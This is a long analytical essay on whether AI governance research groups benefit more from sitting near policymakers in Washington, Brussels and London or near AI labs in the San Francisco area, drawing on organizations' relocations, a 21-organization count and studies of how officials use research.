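# Whether AI governance research needs to be near policymakers or near AI labs

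## What governance research is and the two claims about where it should sit

AI governance research is the study of the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it happens in Washington, Brussels and London, where officials write the rules. Most of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers, or AI labs) are headquartered in and around San Francisco. A research group usually can't be close to both, and people in the field disagree about which matters more.

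One common view is that AI safety work should concentrate near the labs. A competing claim is that one part of that work, governance research, gains more from being near policymakers, meaning legislators, regulators, civil servants, political appointees and their staff. This claim did not originate in a single text. Parts of it appear in career guides, research organizations' descriptions of themselves and essays on how research affects decisions, and people who state one part do not always hold the others.

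### What the research produces

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford in 2018. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2020) proposed a simple model of how governance research has an effect. In this model, research is worth doing if it eventually gives something useful to a person making an important decision. Dafoe's list of such people includes chief executives and AI researchers as well as diplomats, generals and heads of state. The useful thing may be a technical solution, a strategic insight, a competent adviser, or the credibility that gets an expert a hearing.

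Governance research produces analysis that someone with authority can act on. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, sorts this work into problems, options and proposals. The proposals include licensing regimes, safety practices inside labs, treaties between two countries and new international institutions. GovAI groups most of its research under four questions, which have different audiences. Two of them, on regulation and international coordination, are mainly for governments. The third, how a developer should decide whether to release a model, is for the developer. The fourth is about access to computing power, which depends on both public and private decisions.

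Technical safety research instead produces methods or findings about models. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a discipline that includes theoretical work on aligning advanced systems with human interests, as well as technical topics such as adversarial robustness, which is how well a system withstands inputs designed to make it fail. It favors a broad conception of AI safety that includes any effort to reduce harm from AI. Governance research would then be AI safety too, so the useful contrast is with technical safety research. Engineers can use a training method whenever it appears, but a memo on a draft rule loses most of its value once the rule is final.

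The two kinds of research overlap. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in governance, points out that recent policies depend to a good extent on technical solutions that may not exist yet, and that governance institutions lack people who could supply them. For example, a law requiring developers to test their models works only if somebody knows how to test them. Researchers have started to call this overlapping work technical AI governance, which *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". People doing this work may need both models to experiment on and officials to inform, which complicates any simple rule about location.

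### Research, advocacy and lobbying

Advocates and lobbyists work in the same cities as researchers, and sometimes have the same funders, but they do different work. An advocate picks a policy and tries to win support for it, and a lobbyist does this by going directly to legislators and officials. 80,000 Hours' career guide *The US AI policy landscape* describes think tanks as generating and communicating ideas, and advocacy groups as relying more on lobbying, whether in meetings or by getting constituents to call their senators.

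The guide warns that the line can blur, and Peter Wildeford's career is an example. *Peter Wildeford*, a mentor profile from the research training program MATS, lists him as head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which does advocacy "especially in DC", and as a co-founder of a research institute before that. Research and advocacy groups can also share a funder. In 2023, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* traced funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to both that institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

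The distinction between research and advocacy matters here because advocates clearly need to be in the capital. Even if lobbyists do better in Washington, that doesn't show that researchers would. *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts by the head of an advocacy group, estimates that there are three governance researchers for every advocate and calls that ratio backwards because, it argues, most of the research is too abstract to help anyone change a policy. The series was partly a fundraiser, so the estimate comes from an interested party. But whatever the true ratio is, moving closer to policymakers will not by itself make abstract research relevant to a particular decision.

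### The case for being near the labs

The case for being near AI labs rests on access to models, unpublished knowledge and hiring. A developer's newest system exists inside the company before anyone outside can use it, and only a small number of employees can let a researcher examine it early or without its safeguards. Friends and former colleagues also tell each other things that nobody publishes, such as which tests have stopped being informative, or how strictly a company applies its own safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold). Hiring is easier because engineers with the right experience already live near the labs and can change employers without moving.

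The UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gave much the same reasons when it announced a San Francisco office in 2024. In a statement reproduced in CoStar's *British Government's AI Safety Branch Plans First US Hub in San Francisco*, it spoke of tapping Bay Area talent and engaging with the largest labs, as well as cementing relations with the United States. This is decent evidence that people who test models want to be near the developers, but weaker evidence about people who study liability law. UK AISI also did not propose to leave London.

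Another argument applies to governance research in particular. Developers make important decisions that no official makes for them, so someone who wants to inform decisions about AI might reasonably work near them. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of risk one expects. Dafoe observed that the more someone expects danger from a single superintelligent system, perhaps after a brief period of rapid self-improvement, the more sense it makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. Someone who thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity will expect existing social institutions to matter more, and will see opportunities to reduce risk in many more places. People who agree on practical matters such as travel and office rents could therefore still disagree about location.

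### The policy-proximity claim, strong and weak

The strong version of the policy-proximity claim is that governance research does not need labs nearby, because researchers can learn what they need to know about developers by reading, asking on calls or talking to former employees. The weak version is that governance research needs officials more than it needs developers. Someone who holds the weak version can still think a governance group far from any lab misses a good deal.

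The strong version is wrong if some important part of governance research gets noticeably worse away from the labs, and technical AI governance is the obvious part to check. The weak version could still be true in that case. It is wrong only if typical governance groups would gain more from being near developers than from being near officials, which is much harder to establish either way. The strong version also weakens the case for being near labs more than the weak version does, but only for governance research. Neither version gives technical safety researchers a reason to leave San Francisco.

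Dafoe supplied much of the reasoning behind the claim, although he was not writing about cities. He guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies outside the written answer, mainly in the expertise, standing and connections that researchers build while producing it. His main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, but the outcome depended on particulars that nobody could have planned for, including Soviet-American bargaining, the institutional details of the United Nations and the idiosyncrasies of a few men. Dafoe concluded that such moments require experts who can adapt what they know to the problem at hand and who have "trusted access" to the people with power.

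If he is right, a group that only publishes misses most of the purpose of governance research. Researchers can send a report to a capital from anywhere, but it is less clear that they can build trust with officials from a distance. Still, the 80% is a personal estimate with no data behind it, and researchers can build standing and connections among developers as well as officials. Access, meaning a chance to speak with a decision-maker or their staff while a decision is open, also does not guarantee influence, since an official may listen politely and do something else.

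The 80,000 Hours guide says more bluntly that specific people in specific places make AI policy, so where someone works matters enormously. Most of the guide, however, compares institutions rather than cities. A Senate committee aide works in Washington because the committee is there, but that doesn't determine where a researcher outside government should work. The guide also says the biggest drawback of think tank and advocacy work is distance from decision-makers, which makes its impact sporadic and hard to predict. This distance is institutional, so a think tank a mile from the White House has it too.

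### Who decides, and where the developers are

In Washington, the president can move fastest because executive orders can change what agencies do overnight, though they cannot override a statute. A December 2025 order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In October 2026, President Trump added a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force coordinates strategy and has 120 days to send him recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

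Congress sets the budget, and only Congress can pass binding national laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December, though several state legislatures had gone ahead with their own. The pending FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

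The Department of Commerce already has strong power over an input to AI because it decides which advanced chips companies may export. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing approval of nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency, can investigate and sue AI companies under consumer protection and competition law.

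Commerce also houses the center that tests AI models for the federal government, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A longer Spanish version, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

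In Brussels, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, amend and adopt them. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand information from providers and evaluate their models. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed the Commission to fine providers from August 2026.

In London, Parliament legislates and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology leads on AI policy. UK AISI, part of that department, tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation but is not a regulator.

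Being near officials in Brussels therefore means being near people who apply a law that already covers frontier models, while in Washington, outside chip exports, it largely means being near people who may write such a law. The safety commitments that leading companies made at the White House in September are voluntary, as MeriTalk notes, so many decisions remain with the companies. Democrats won both chambers in November, so committee chairs will change in January, and contacts in the old majority may become less useful.

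The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google and Meta are nearby, in Mountain View and Menlo Park, but Google DeepMind, which builds Google's frontier models, is based in London. The main developers outside the United States and Britain include DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou and Mistral in Paris. None of these companies has its headquarters in Washington or Brussels.

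### Three things the claim can mean

Someone who says that governance research belongs near policymakers may only be describing where research groups are. The forum post *There should be more AI safety hubs* lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington as the places with the most AI safety talent. Such a list is easy to check, but it shows little about whether being there helps the research, since groups choose locations for many reasons. GovAI, for example, started in Oxford, where its founder held a post.

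The claim can also be about which location benefits a group most. Testing this requires comparing the same group in two places, with its staff and subject held fixed, rather than comparing Washington groups with Californian ones. People whose work suits Congress tend to choose Washington, so Washington groups would probably have more influence on Congress than the average Californian group even if location had no effect. The answer also depends on what counts as a benefit, because a move may get a group many more meetings without improving any decision.

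Where groups *ought* to be is a further question, because it also depends on the drawbacks of each location and on what other groups are doing. The forum post on hubs argues for spreading out because mid-career people often cannot relocate and too much concentration leads to groupthink. It concedes that drawing people away from the existing centers could do net harm if concentration has large benefits. The best location for one group also doesn't determine how the whole field should be distributed. The twentieth governance group in Washington probably adds less than the first did, even if all twenty were right to think they would get more done there. Dafoe wanted the field to become a "Metropolis", densely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking, and it could do that with groups in several cities.

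## Where AI governance organizations are and why they say they moved

It is hard to check whether governance groups already sit near officials, because an organization's address can be a poor guide to where its people work. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, gives a postal address in Boston on its *Contact us* page, but its *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* names Washington and Cambridge, England, as its two main hubs and mentions staff around the world. Two directories place the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that Peter Wildeford co-founded, in different cities. Idealist's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists it under Washington, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS)* lists it under San Francisco. Washington is more likely, since Semafor counted IAPS among the city's new think tanks in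 2023. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, gives its location only as "the US and Europe" in its *Press Room*.

### A count of 21 organizations

The table below lists nonprofit and university groups that publish their own research on how governments or developers should govern AI. This excludes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which mainly places fellows in government, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which mainly does advocacy. Both are in Washington. The table covers a sample of well-known groups that publish in English, chosen partly to include several outside the capitals.

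The locations for GovAI, LawAI, The Future Society and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) come from the organizations' own pages, and Carnegie's come from the office list on the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *AI x Governance* page. Most of the other rows give generally known headquarters and founding years, and may miss a small office or a recent move. A dash means that no other office is known or that the founding year is uncertain.

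| Organization | Founded | Main base | Other offices | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | Washington | — | US policymakers |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2007 | Washington | — | US national security officials |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 1910 | Washington | Brussels, Berlin, New Delhi, Beirut, Singapore | Foreign policy officials in several countries |
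| IAPS | 2023 | Washington (listings differ) | — | Policymakers and industry leaders |
| GovAI | 2016 | London | Washington | Governments and AI developers |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | — | London | — | UK government |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 2018 | London | — | UK and EU policymakers, the public |
| CFG | 2021 | Brussels | — | EU policymakers |
| Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) | 1983 | Brussels | — | EU policymakers |
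| Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI | 2019 | Stanford | — | Academics, industry, policymakers |
| METR (policy staff) | 2023 | Berkeley | — | AI developers and governments |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (governance team) | 2000 | Berkeley | — | Policymakers and the public |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | San Francisco | — | Companies and civil society |
| RAND | 1948 | Santa Monica | Washington area, Pittsburgh, Boston, Cambridge (England), Brussels | US government |
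| AI Now Institute | 2017 | New York | — | Policymakers and advocates |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | — | Oxford | — | Academics and policymakers |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge (England) | — | Academics and policymakers |
| SaferAI | — | Paris | — | Regulators, standards bodies, developers |
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | 2021 | Geneva | — | UN diplomats |
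| LawAI | 2020 | Washington and Cambridge (England) | — | Policymakers, regulators, industry |
| The Future Society | 2014 | US and Europe, no single city | — | Policymakers |

Nine of the 21 organizations have their main base in Washington (four), London (three) or Brussels (two). Four are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, six are in six other cities, and two have no single base. Counting branch offices raises Washington's total to seven, with the addition of GovAI, LawAI and RAND, and Brussels' total to four, with Carnegie and RAND. At least 11 of the 21 have an office in one of the three capitals.

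Audience tracks location more closely than these totals suggest. Six of the organizations (CSET, CNAS, CFG, CEPS, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND) write mainly for one government or for the EU institutions, and all but RAND are headquartered in the same capital as their audience. Groups in the Bay Area and at universities tend to have more mixed audiences. But it is hard to tell whether the audience or the location came first, because a group based in Brussels will probably end up writing for EU officials whatever it originally planned.

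The count gives RAND, which has a very large staff, the same weight as a small nonprofit in Paris, and it leaves out where remote researchers live. Nine in 21 is not an estimate of the field's true share, because choosing different groups outside the capitals would change it. The count also can't show whether location helped anyone's research. Organizations that changed cities are more informative, because they had to decide that the new place was worth the trouble of moving.

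### GovAI's moves to London and Washington

GovAI has moved more often than most of these groups and has publicly explained why. GovAI (2026) says it was founded at Yale University in 2016. Dafoe taught there before he went to Oxford, so GovAI was probably based at each university because he worked there. It later left the University of Oxford, and by the end of 2024 it had spent about three years establishing itself as an independent organization, with its British staff still in the city.

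GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) announced that these staff would move to London and gave three reasons, only one of which concerned policymakers: London had more people to hire, it was nearer to policymakers, and it would bring GovAI closer to other civil society groups. GovAI gave these reasons before the move, which makes them a bit more credible than an explanation given afterward, although annual reports are partly for donors and tend to present decisions in a good light.

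The move to London was meant to let GovAI realize these benefits "more completely", since it already had some of them in Oxford. Oxford is about an hour from London by train, and GovAI described 2024, its last full year there, as its most active yet for policy engagement. That year it published papers on safety cases with UK AISI and held a workshop with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on the British government's planned AI bill. Although GovAI had no office in Brussels, one of its directors, Markus Anderljung, became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

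It had much less contact with American policymakers that year. Its main dealings were with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, partly through three written responses to requests for information. Distance could explain this, but so could the fact that its staff were mostly in Britain and knew British and European policy best.

GovAI moved to its new office in King's Cross in April 2025. Google DeepMind was an early tenant in the area, according to City AM's *King’s Cross puts London on the AI map*, so the move brought GovAI closer to a frontier developer as well as to the government.

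GovAI's own records don't clearly show whether the move increased its contact with officials. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its most active year for policy engagement, but GovAI had used the same words about 2024, and it lists four notable events for each year. One of the 2025 events had unusually senior guests, with the minister for AI and the Prime Minister's AI adviser both speaking at the King's Cross office in November. But GovAI had also grown by then, and a larger organization can attract more senior speakers wherever it is based.

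The costs are easier to see.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at end of year | 30 | 40 |
| Seasonal fellows | 36 | 81 |
| Total spending | $6.07 million | $11.9 million |
| Share spent on facilities and equipment | about 10% | about 20% |
| Implied spending on facilities and equipment | about $0.6 million | about $2.4 million |

(The director's note in the 2025 report gives 74 fellows. The figure of 81 matches the 125% growth that GovAI reports elsewhere in the same document.)

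GovAI's spending on facilities and equipment roughly quadrupled while its full-time staff grew by a third. The increase in this spending, about $1.8 million, was some 30% of the growth in GovAI's total budget. This overstates the lasting cost of being in central London, because the 2025 figure includes a one-off fit-out that GovAI does not separate from rent. GovAI plans to add up to 30 staff over the coming years, which would spread the rent over more people. The fellowship had also more than doubled, so some of the extra space would have cost money in Oxford too. Even so, the office probably used money that could have paid for several researchers, at least in the first year. GovAI had warned that moving would disrupt its staff, but it published no figures on departures or lost time.

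GovAI had been sending comments to US agencies since at least 2022 without permanent staff in Washington, so it knew what it could do from abroad. It ran its first Washington fellowship in the fall of 2025, with 13 fellows, and a second in the summer of 2026, with 17. On November 13, 2026, it announced a permanent office in the city. GovAI now describes expanding in Washington as one of its central goals. It says the next few years will be critical for US policy and that demand for expertise in Washington is growing quickly.

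GovAI's *DC Chief of Staff*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, offers the chance to work "where AI policy is being decided". GovAI said it had launched its Washington office the year before, but the new hire would still help find and set up premises. The advertisement put the US policy research team at six people. The November announcement put it at five and said GovAI hoped to reach dozens.

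The same advertisement mentions remote staff in San Francisco but no office there, even though GovAI advises AI companies as well as governments. This may mean GovAI expects to gain more from being near officials than developers. But it has not publicly compared the two, and a few well-connected remote staff may already give it most of the benefits of a San Francisco office.

### Reasons given in Washington, Brussels and elsewhere

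CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, makes the most direct case for being physically close to policymakers. In Georgetown's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, CSET's founding director said the university's Washington location was ideal for engaging directly with the policy community. The offices would be next to the Capitol, which Matheny called important because interacting with lawmakers and policymakers was critical to CSET's goals. Location was one of several attractions, as he also praised Georgetown's strengths in policy, ethics and law and the group of technology scholars forming there. The interview was published on Georgetown's own website, so it was unlikely to discuss the drawbacks at length.

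Matheny's reasoning starts with CSET's audience. CSET says its purpose since its founding in early 2019 has been to provide policymakers with analysis of emerging technologies, which is an obvious reason to be near Congress. A group that studies how developers should write their safety frameworks could agree with him and still prefer another city.

The clearest case in Brussels is CFG, which opened its first office in Rotterdam in 2022 as the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG) and established its headquarters in Brussels in September 2023. ICFG's *Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023) does not explicitly give a reason for the change of city, but it states the principle behind it, that people who want large-scale change "always need to work closely together with law- and policymakers", and names EU policymakers as the group's audience. CFG's *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025) gives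 a reason for choosing the EU in particular, which is CFG's belief that influencing EU policy also lets it shape international governance. The organization remains a Dutch foundation and employs its Brussels staff through a Belgian association.

CFG grew quickly after the move. CFG (2024) described going from a handful of staff in late 2023 to almost 40 experts and fellows within 12 months. In 2025, it hosted more than 650 guests at events in Brussels. Some of this growth would surely have happened in Rotterdam, because one foundation had promised €2 million a year for the first five years. CFG also secured briefings in 2025 with officials in seven countries, including Italy, Finland and Denmark, on climate interventions. An office in Brussels was evidently no substitute for traveling to national capitals. (CFG has since spun out its advanced AI programme as an independent foundation, Arq,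 though it continues to work on AI itself.)

CFG moved from Rotterdam to Brussels, less than two hours away by train, and GovAI moved from Oxford to London, also an easy trip. Both could already meet officials and return the same day, so they presumably wanted something that day trips did not provide. For GovAI at least, that may have been access to staff and neighboring organizations as much as to officials.

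LawAI has a team working on EU law but no hub in Brussels, which is evidence against a strict rule that governance researchers must work near the officials they write for. Its European hub is in Cambridge, where its director, Christoph Winter, teaches. It also has a separate team for US law and an American hub in Washington. Its core staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Individual staff may well live in Brussels, however, and legal analysis is perhaps easier to do from a distance than most policy work because much of the raw material is public.

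Partnership on AI, a San Francisco organization that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has set up a European Steering Committee, which is cheaper than an office. The committee is its first regional body, and Partnership on AI named UK AISI, the EU AI Office and the OECD as examples of the region's important institutions. A committee can supply advice and introductions, though its members have other jobs.

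### Other explanations for the clustering

Organizations may cluster in capitals for reasons that have little to do with being near officials, and the reasons they publish may not be the main ones.

Funding may partly explain why these groups cluster in Washington. In 2023, Semafor found that most of the new AI think tanks there had links to effective altruism, a charitable movement whose largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). IAPS, for example, got its money from Rethink Priorities, a think tank that had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for AI governance the year before. If one funder wanted groups in Washington, the cluster might reflect that funder's preferences rather than several independent judgments.

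Open Philanthropy, however, was headquartered in San Francisco and also funded groups in the Bay Area, so being close to the funder would have been a reason to locate there instead. Groups with different backers chose Washington too. According to Semafor, the founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation was funding it entirely himself, and the AI Policy Institute had started with anonymous donors from technology and finance. These two are imperfect tests because both wanted to influence legislators directly, so they had a reason to be in Washington whoever funded them. CFG is a better test because it does research. Its early money came from a Dutch foundation, and it still chose a capital. Funding may explain a group's size better than its location. CSET's main funder, for instance, raised its total support to more than $100 million after the center was established in Washington.

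Talent is a stronger explanation, since GovAI listed it first. But GovAI had plenty of junior applicants in Oxford. Applications for its fellowships there rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, before the move. They nearly doubled in 2025, when the places were in London and Washington, but that was slower growth than the year before. If Oxford did limit GovAI's hiring, the people GovAI missed were more likely to be experienced staff whose families, partners' jobs or government careers kept them in London.

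Brussels fits the talent explanation less well. *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, a forum post by Gergő seeking people to start a new group there, described both the AI safety community and the EU AI Office as short of senior talent. The city has plenty of people who know EU law and procedure, but a group looking mainly for people who already knew AI safety would be unlikely to have started there. The institutions can also increase the supply of talent. In a comment on the post, a former fellow of a program that helps people into EU policy bodies noted that many fellows go on to six-month internships at AI-focused think tanks or civil society organizations. People who come for the government jobs become part of the talent pool, which makes it hard to treat talent and closeness to officials as separate causes.

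Some of the clustering predates AI governance as a field. Carnegie was in Washington for about a century before it had an AI program, and CNAS and CEPS also chose their cities before the field existed, so their locations aren't evidence of what AI governance research needs. Without these three and RAND, the capitals' share of the table falls from nine in 21 to six in 17, and Washington has only two headquarters, compared with four in the Bay Area. The older think tanks may have settled in capitals to be near officials, in which case proximity still explains the pattern, but the reason applies to policy research in general.

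RAND is some evidence against the argument that policy research needs to be near policymakers. It began in Santa Monica in the 1940s as a research project for the US Air Force, whose leaders were across the country, and it became one of the best-known policy research organizations in the world. But it later opened an office in the Washington area, and it had a military sponsor already committed to reading its work, which a new AI think tank usually doesn't have.

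Imitation is the hardest explanation to test. Several AI groups appeared in Washington within a few months in 2023. They may have copied one another, or their founders may have reacted independently to ChatGPT, which had just made AI one of the busiest topics in Congress. Either would explain the timing. GovAI's third reason, closer ties to other civil society organizations, is close to an admission that groups go where other groups are. That is rational, since neighbors can share events, drafts and job candidates. Semafor's reporting that IAPS was coordinating with CNAS suggests that such ties were useful in Washington as well. But the benefit would exist in any city with enough governance groups, even one with no officials.

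Brussels in 2023 came close to being a capital with many officials but few AI governance groups, the kind of case that would help separate the two explanations. It had established think tanks, such as the European Policy Centre, which launched in 1996 according to its *About us* page. But On Think Tanks describes the city's think tanks as tending to focus on foreign and security policy, and says many struggle to secure even minimal funding. CFG therefore had no large AI governance cluster to follow there and no easy local funding, while the EU was in the final months of negotiating the AI Act.

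## How regular contact with officials gets research used

An office in a capital helps a research group only if contact with officials affects whether or how its research is used. Someone has to find out which question officials are trying to settle and answer it before they decide. Officials have to trust the researcher enough to ask or listen, and they need the answer in a form they can put into a bill or a rule. An agency then has to carry out the decision, often with many details still open. Being nearby could help at each step, but probably more at some than at others.

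In economic geography, Storper and Venables (2004) argued in *Buzz* that economists cannot fully explain why economic activity concentrates in cities without accounting for face-to-face contact. Such contact is an efficient way to communicate, helps solve incentive problems, lets people socialize and learn, and motivates them. It helps with incentives because someone who gives up an afternoon to attend a meeting shows that they take the relationship seriously, whereas an email takes too little effort to show that.

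Storper and Venables thought face-to-face contact particularly important where information is imperfect, changes quickly and is hard to write down. Negotiations over a bill fit this description much better than a statute already in force does, because the draft keeps changing and people rarely put their real objections on paper. But Storper and Venables were writing about urban economies, and they did not estimate what a governance researcher would gain from such contact.

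### Finding the right question in time

Officials publish some of their questions. When a US agency issues a request for information, anyone can read it and reply, as GovAI did from Britain. But by then the agency has usually decided what to ask about. Researchers who want to know earlier need what *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) calls political intelligence, such as how other legislators will react to a provision and how many votes it has. People tend to pass this on in conversation. *AI policy in the US government*, by 80,000 Hours, tells readers considering government jobs that officials often make decisions through informal conversations rather than formal processes. Although this is career advice rather than a measurement, it makes learning officials' questions early the step where being in the same city most plausibly helps.

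Regular contact can still fail, because most officials have little to pass on. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group in Washington called the Center for AI Policy, guessed that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. A former employee repeats his guess in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, a forum post about the group's closure. Both thought Congress needed more advocates, so they had a reason to favor a low number. If the guess is roughly right, though, a researcher could go to receptions on Capitol Hill for months without meeting anyone who knows which AI question is open. The useful contacts are the few aides who work on AI, especially committee aides, who do more of the drafting.

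Researchers who hear about a question early still have to answer it in time for officials to use the answer. After the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed an order to freeze the assets of designated terrorists within 12 days, and Congress passed the Patriot Act in about six weeks. Few research projects take as little as six weeks, so anyone who informed those measures was probably using work and expertise they already had. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to build up knowledge and connections before an issue becomes urgent. Its example is COVID-19, when longtime biosecurity specialists very quickly became trusted advisers.

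Being near policymakers can help a group judge which paper to finish first and when to send it, though it doesn't make the research faster. A phone call from a well-placed aide would help in the same way, so the benefit comes from knowing the aide and only indirectly from being nearby. A group can also spend years preparing for an opportunity that never comes.

### Getting officials to trust a researcher

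Politicians can't become experts on everything they vote on, so they rely on people they trust. When asked what helps them use research, policymakers often mention contact with researchers. *Health Policy-Makers' Perceptions of Their Use of Evidence* (Innvær et al., 2002) reviewed 24 studies covering 2,041 interviews. Personal contact was reported as a help in 13 of the studies, as often as timely and relevant research. Summaries with recommendations were reported as a help in 11, and mutual mistrust as a barrier in eight. *A Systematic Review of Barriers to and Facilitators of the Use of Evidence by Policymakers* (Oliver et al., 2014) added 145 newer studies, still mostly about health. The most commonly reported helps were collaboration and better relationships, while the most commonly reported barriers were poor access to good research and late results.

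These reviews are evidence about relationships and timing. They don't show that distance matters, because a policymaker can have personal contact with a researcher in another city. The interviews also depend on memory, and an official who liked a study for other reasons may later recall its author as a helpful contact.

Experiments can avoid that problem. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment on who gets a meeting in Congress. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action emailed 191 House offices and asked each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members to discuss a bill to ban a chemical. All of these members had given money to political campaigns. The email to 64 randomly chosen offices called them donors, while the otherwise identical email to the other 127 called them constituents.

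| Most senior person the office offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| Legislative assistant or district director | 25.2% | 18.8% |
| Other district staff | 12.6% | 10.9% |
| No meeting | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors met with a member of Congress or a chief of staff 12.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% for constituents. Those percentages represent only eight offices and three offices, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. The experiment measured the effect of donating, and the meetings took place through offices in the members' home districts, so it cannot show whether being in Washington helps.

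It does suggest that low-level access is fairly easy to get. Even without mention of donations, 43% of offices agreed to some kind of meeting after at most two emails. A researcher from another state might do worse because they are not a constituent. A meeting also doesn't guarantee a result. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share was the same in both groups.

Money may matter less elsewhere in government. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tested how local governments in five states handled public records requests and found no evidence that donors had better access (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*).

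Studies of seating plans come closer to testing the effect of distance itself. The European Parliament seats most members alphabetically within their political group, so researchers can separate the effect of sitting together from the tendency of like-minded people to choose seats together. *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon, Fisman and Kamenica, 2018) analyzed members' votes from 2006 to 2010. Two members of the same group voted differently 8.55% of the time on average, and sitting side by side reduced this by 0.6 percentage points, or about 7%. In votes with a margin of 1% or less, the reduction was nearly two percentage points. Part of the effect persisted when members who had sat together in Strasbourg later voted in Brussels, where the seating plan was different.

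In Iceland, legislators draw numbered balls to decide where they sit. *Roll-call voting under random seating assignment* (Darmofal, Finocchiaro and Indridason, 2023) reports more than 20,000 estimates based on this lottery and finds little evidence that neighbors vote alike. Seating was less likely to affect votes there, because party discipline is high and the chamber is so small that everyone sits close together. An earlier study by Rogowski and Sinclair used a lottery for offices in the US House and found no effect of office location on legislative behavior, but Harmon and colleagues point out that its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

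These seating studies measured small distances between people who already work in the same building. None compared research groups with and without an office in Washington or Brussels. Regular contact might help a researcher more than it helps a legislator, because the researcher starts as a stranger, or less, because officials don't need to get along with someone who has no vote. A group can build these relationships sooner by hiring a former official whom government staff already know.

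### Giving an office text it can use

Once an official is willing to listen, the next obstacle is usually time. Legislators have to spread limited time, staff and expertise over many issues. Hall and Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mainly help with this shortage. By supplying analysis, intelligence or draft language, a lobbyist lets a friendly office do more on an issue they both care about. This would explain why lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them, a pattern political scientists had long noticed and one that makes little sense if lobbyists are trying to change minds or buy votes.

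In their model, the legislator values progress on the lobbyist's issue, *P*<sub>a</sub>, and progress on all other issues, *P*<sub>o</sub>. A budget line shows the combinations that the office can achieve with its resources, so more of one means less of the other. Persuasion would change how much the legislator cares about *P*<sub>a</sub>, while help moves the budget line outward without changing the legislator's preferences.

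How much *P*<sub>a</sub> rises depends on the kind of help. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 10 of them on AI. A researcher who hands over a finished speech might save the office five hours. If its priorities stay the same, it will put only about half an hour of that back into AI and the rest into other work.

Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant: the more effort a legislator's office puts in, the more help it gets. A researcher who offers to work through an amendment with an aide is useful only if the aide works on it too. That help lets the office achieve more with each hour it spends on AI, so it may move hours from other issues.

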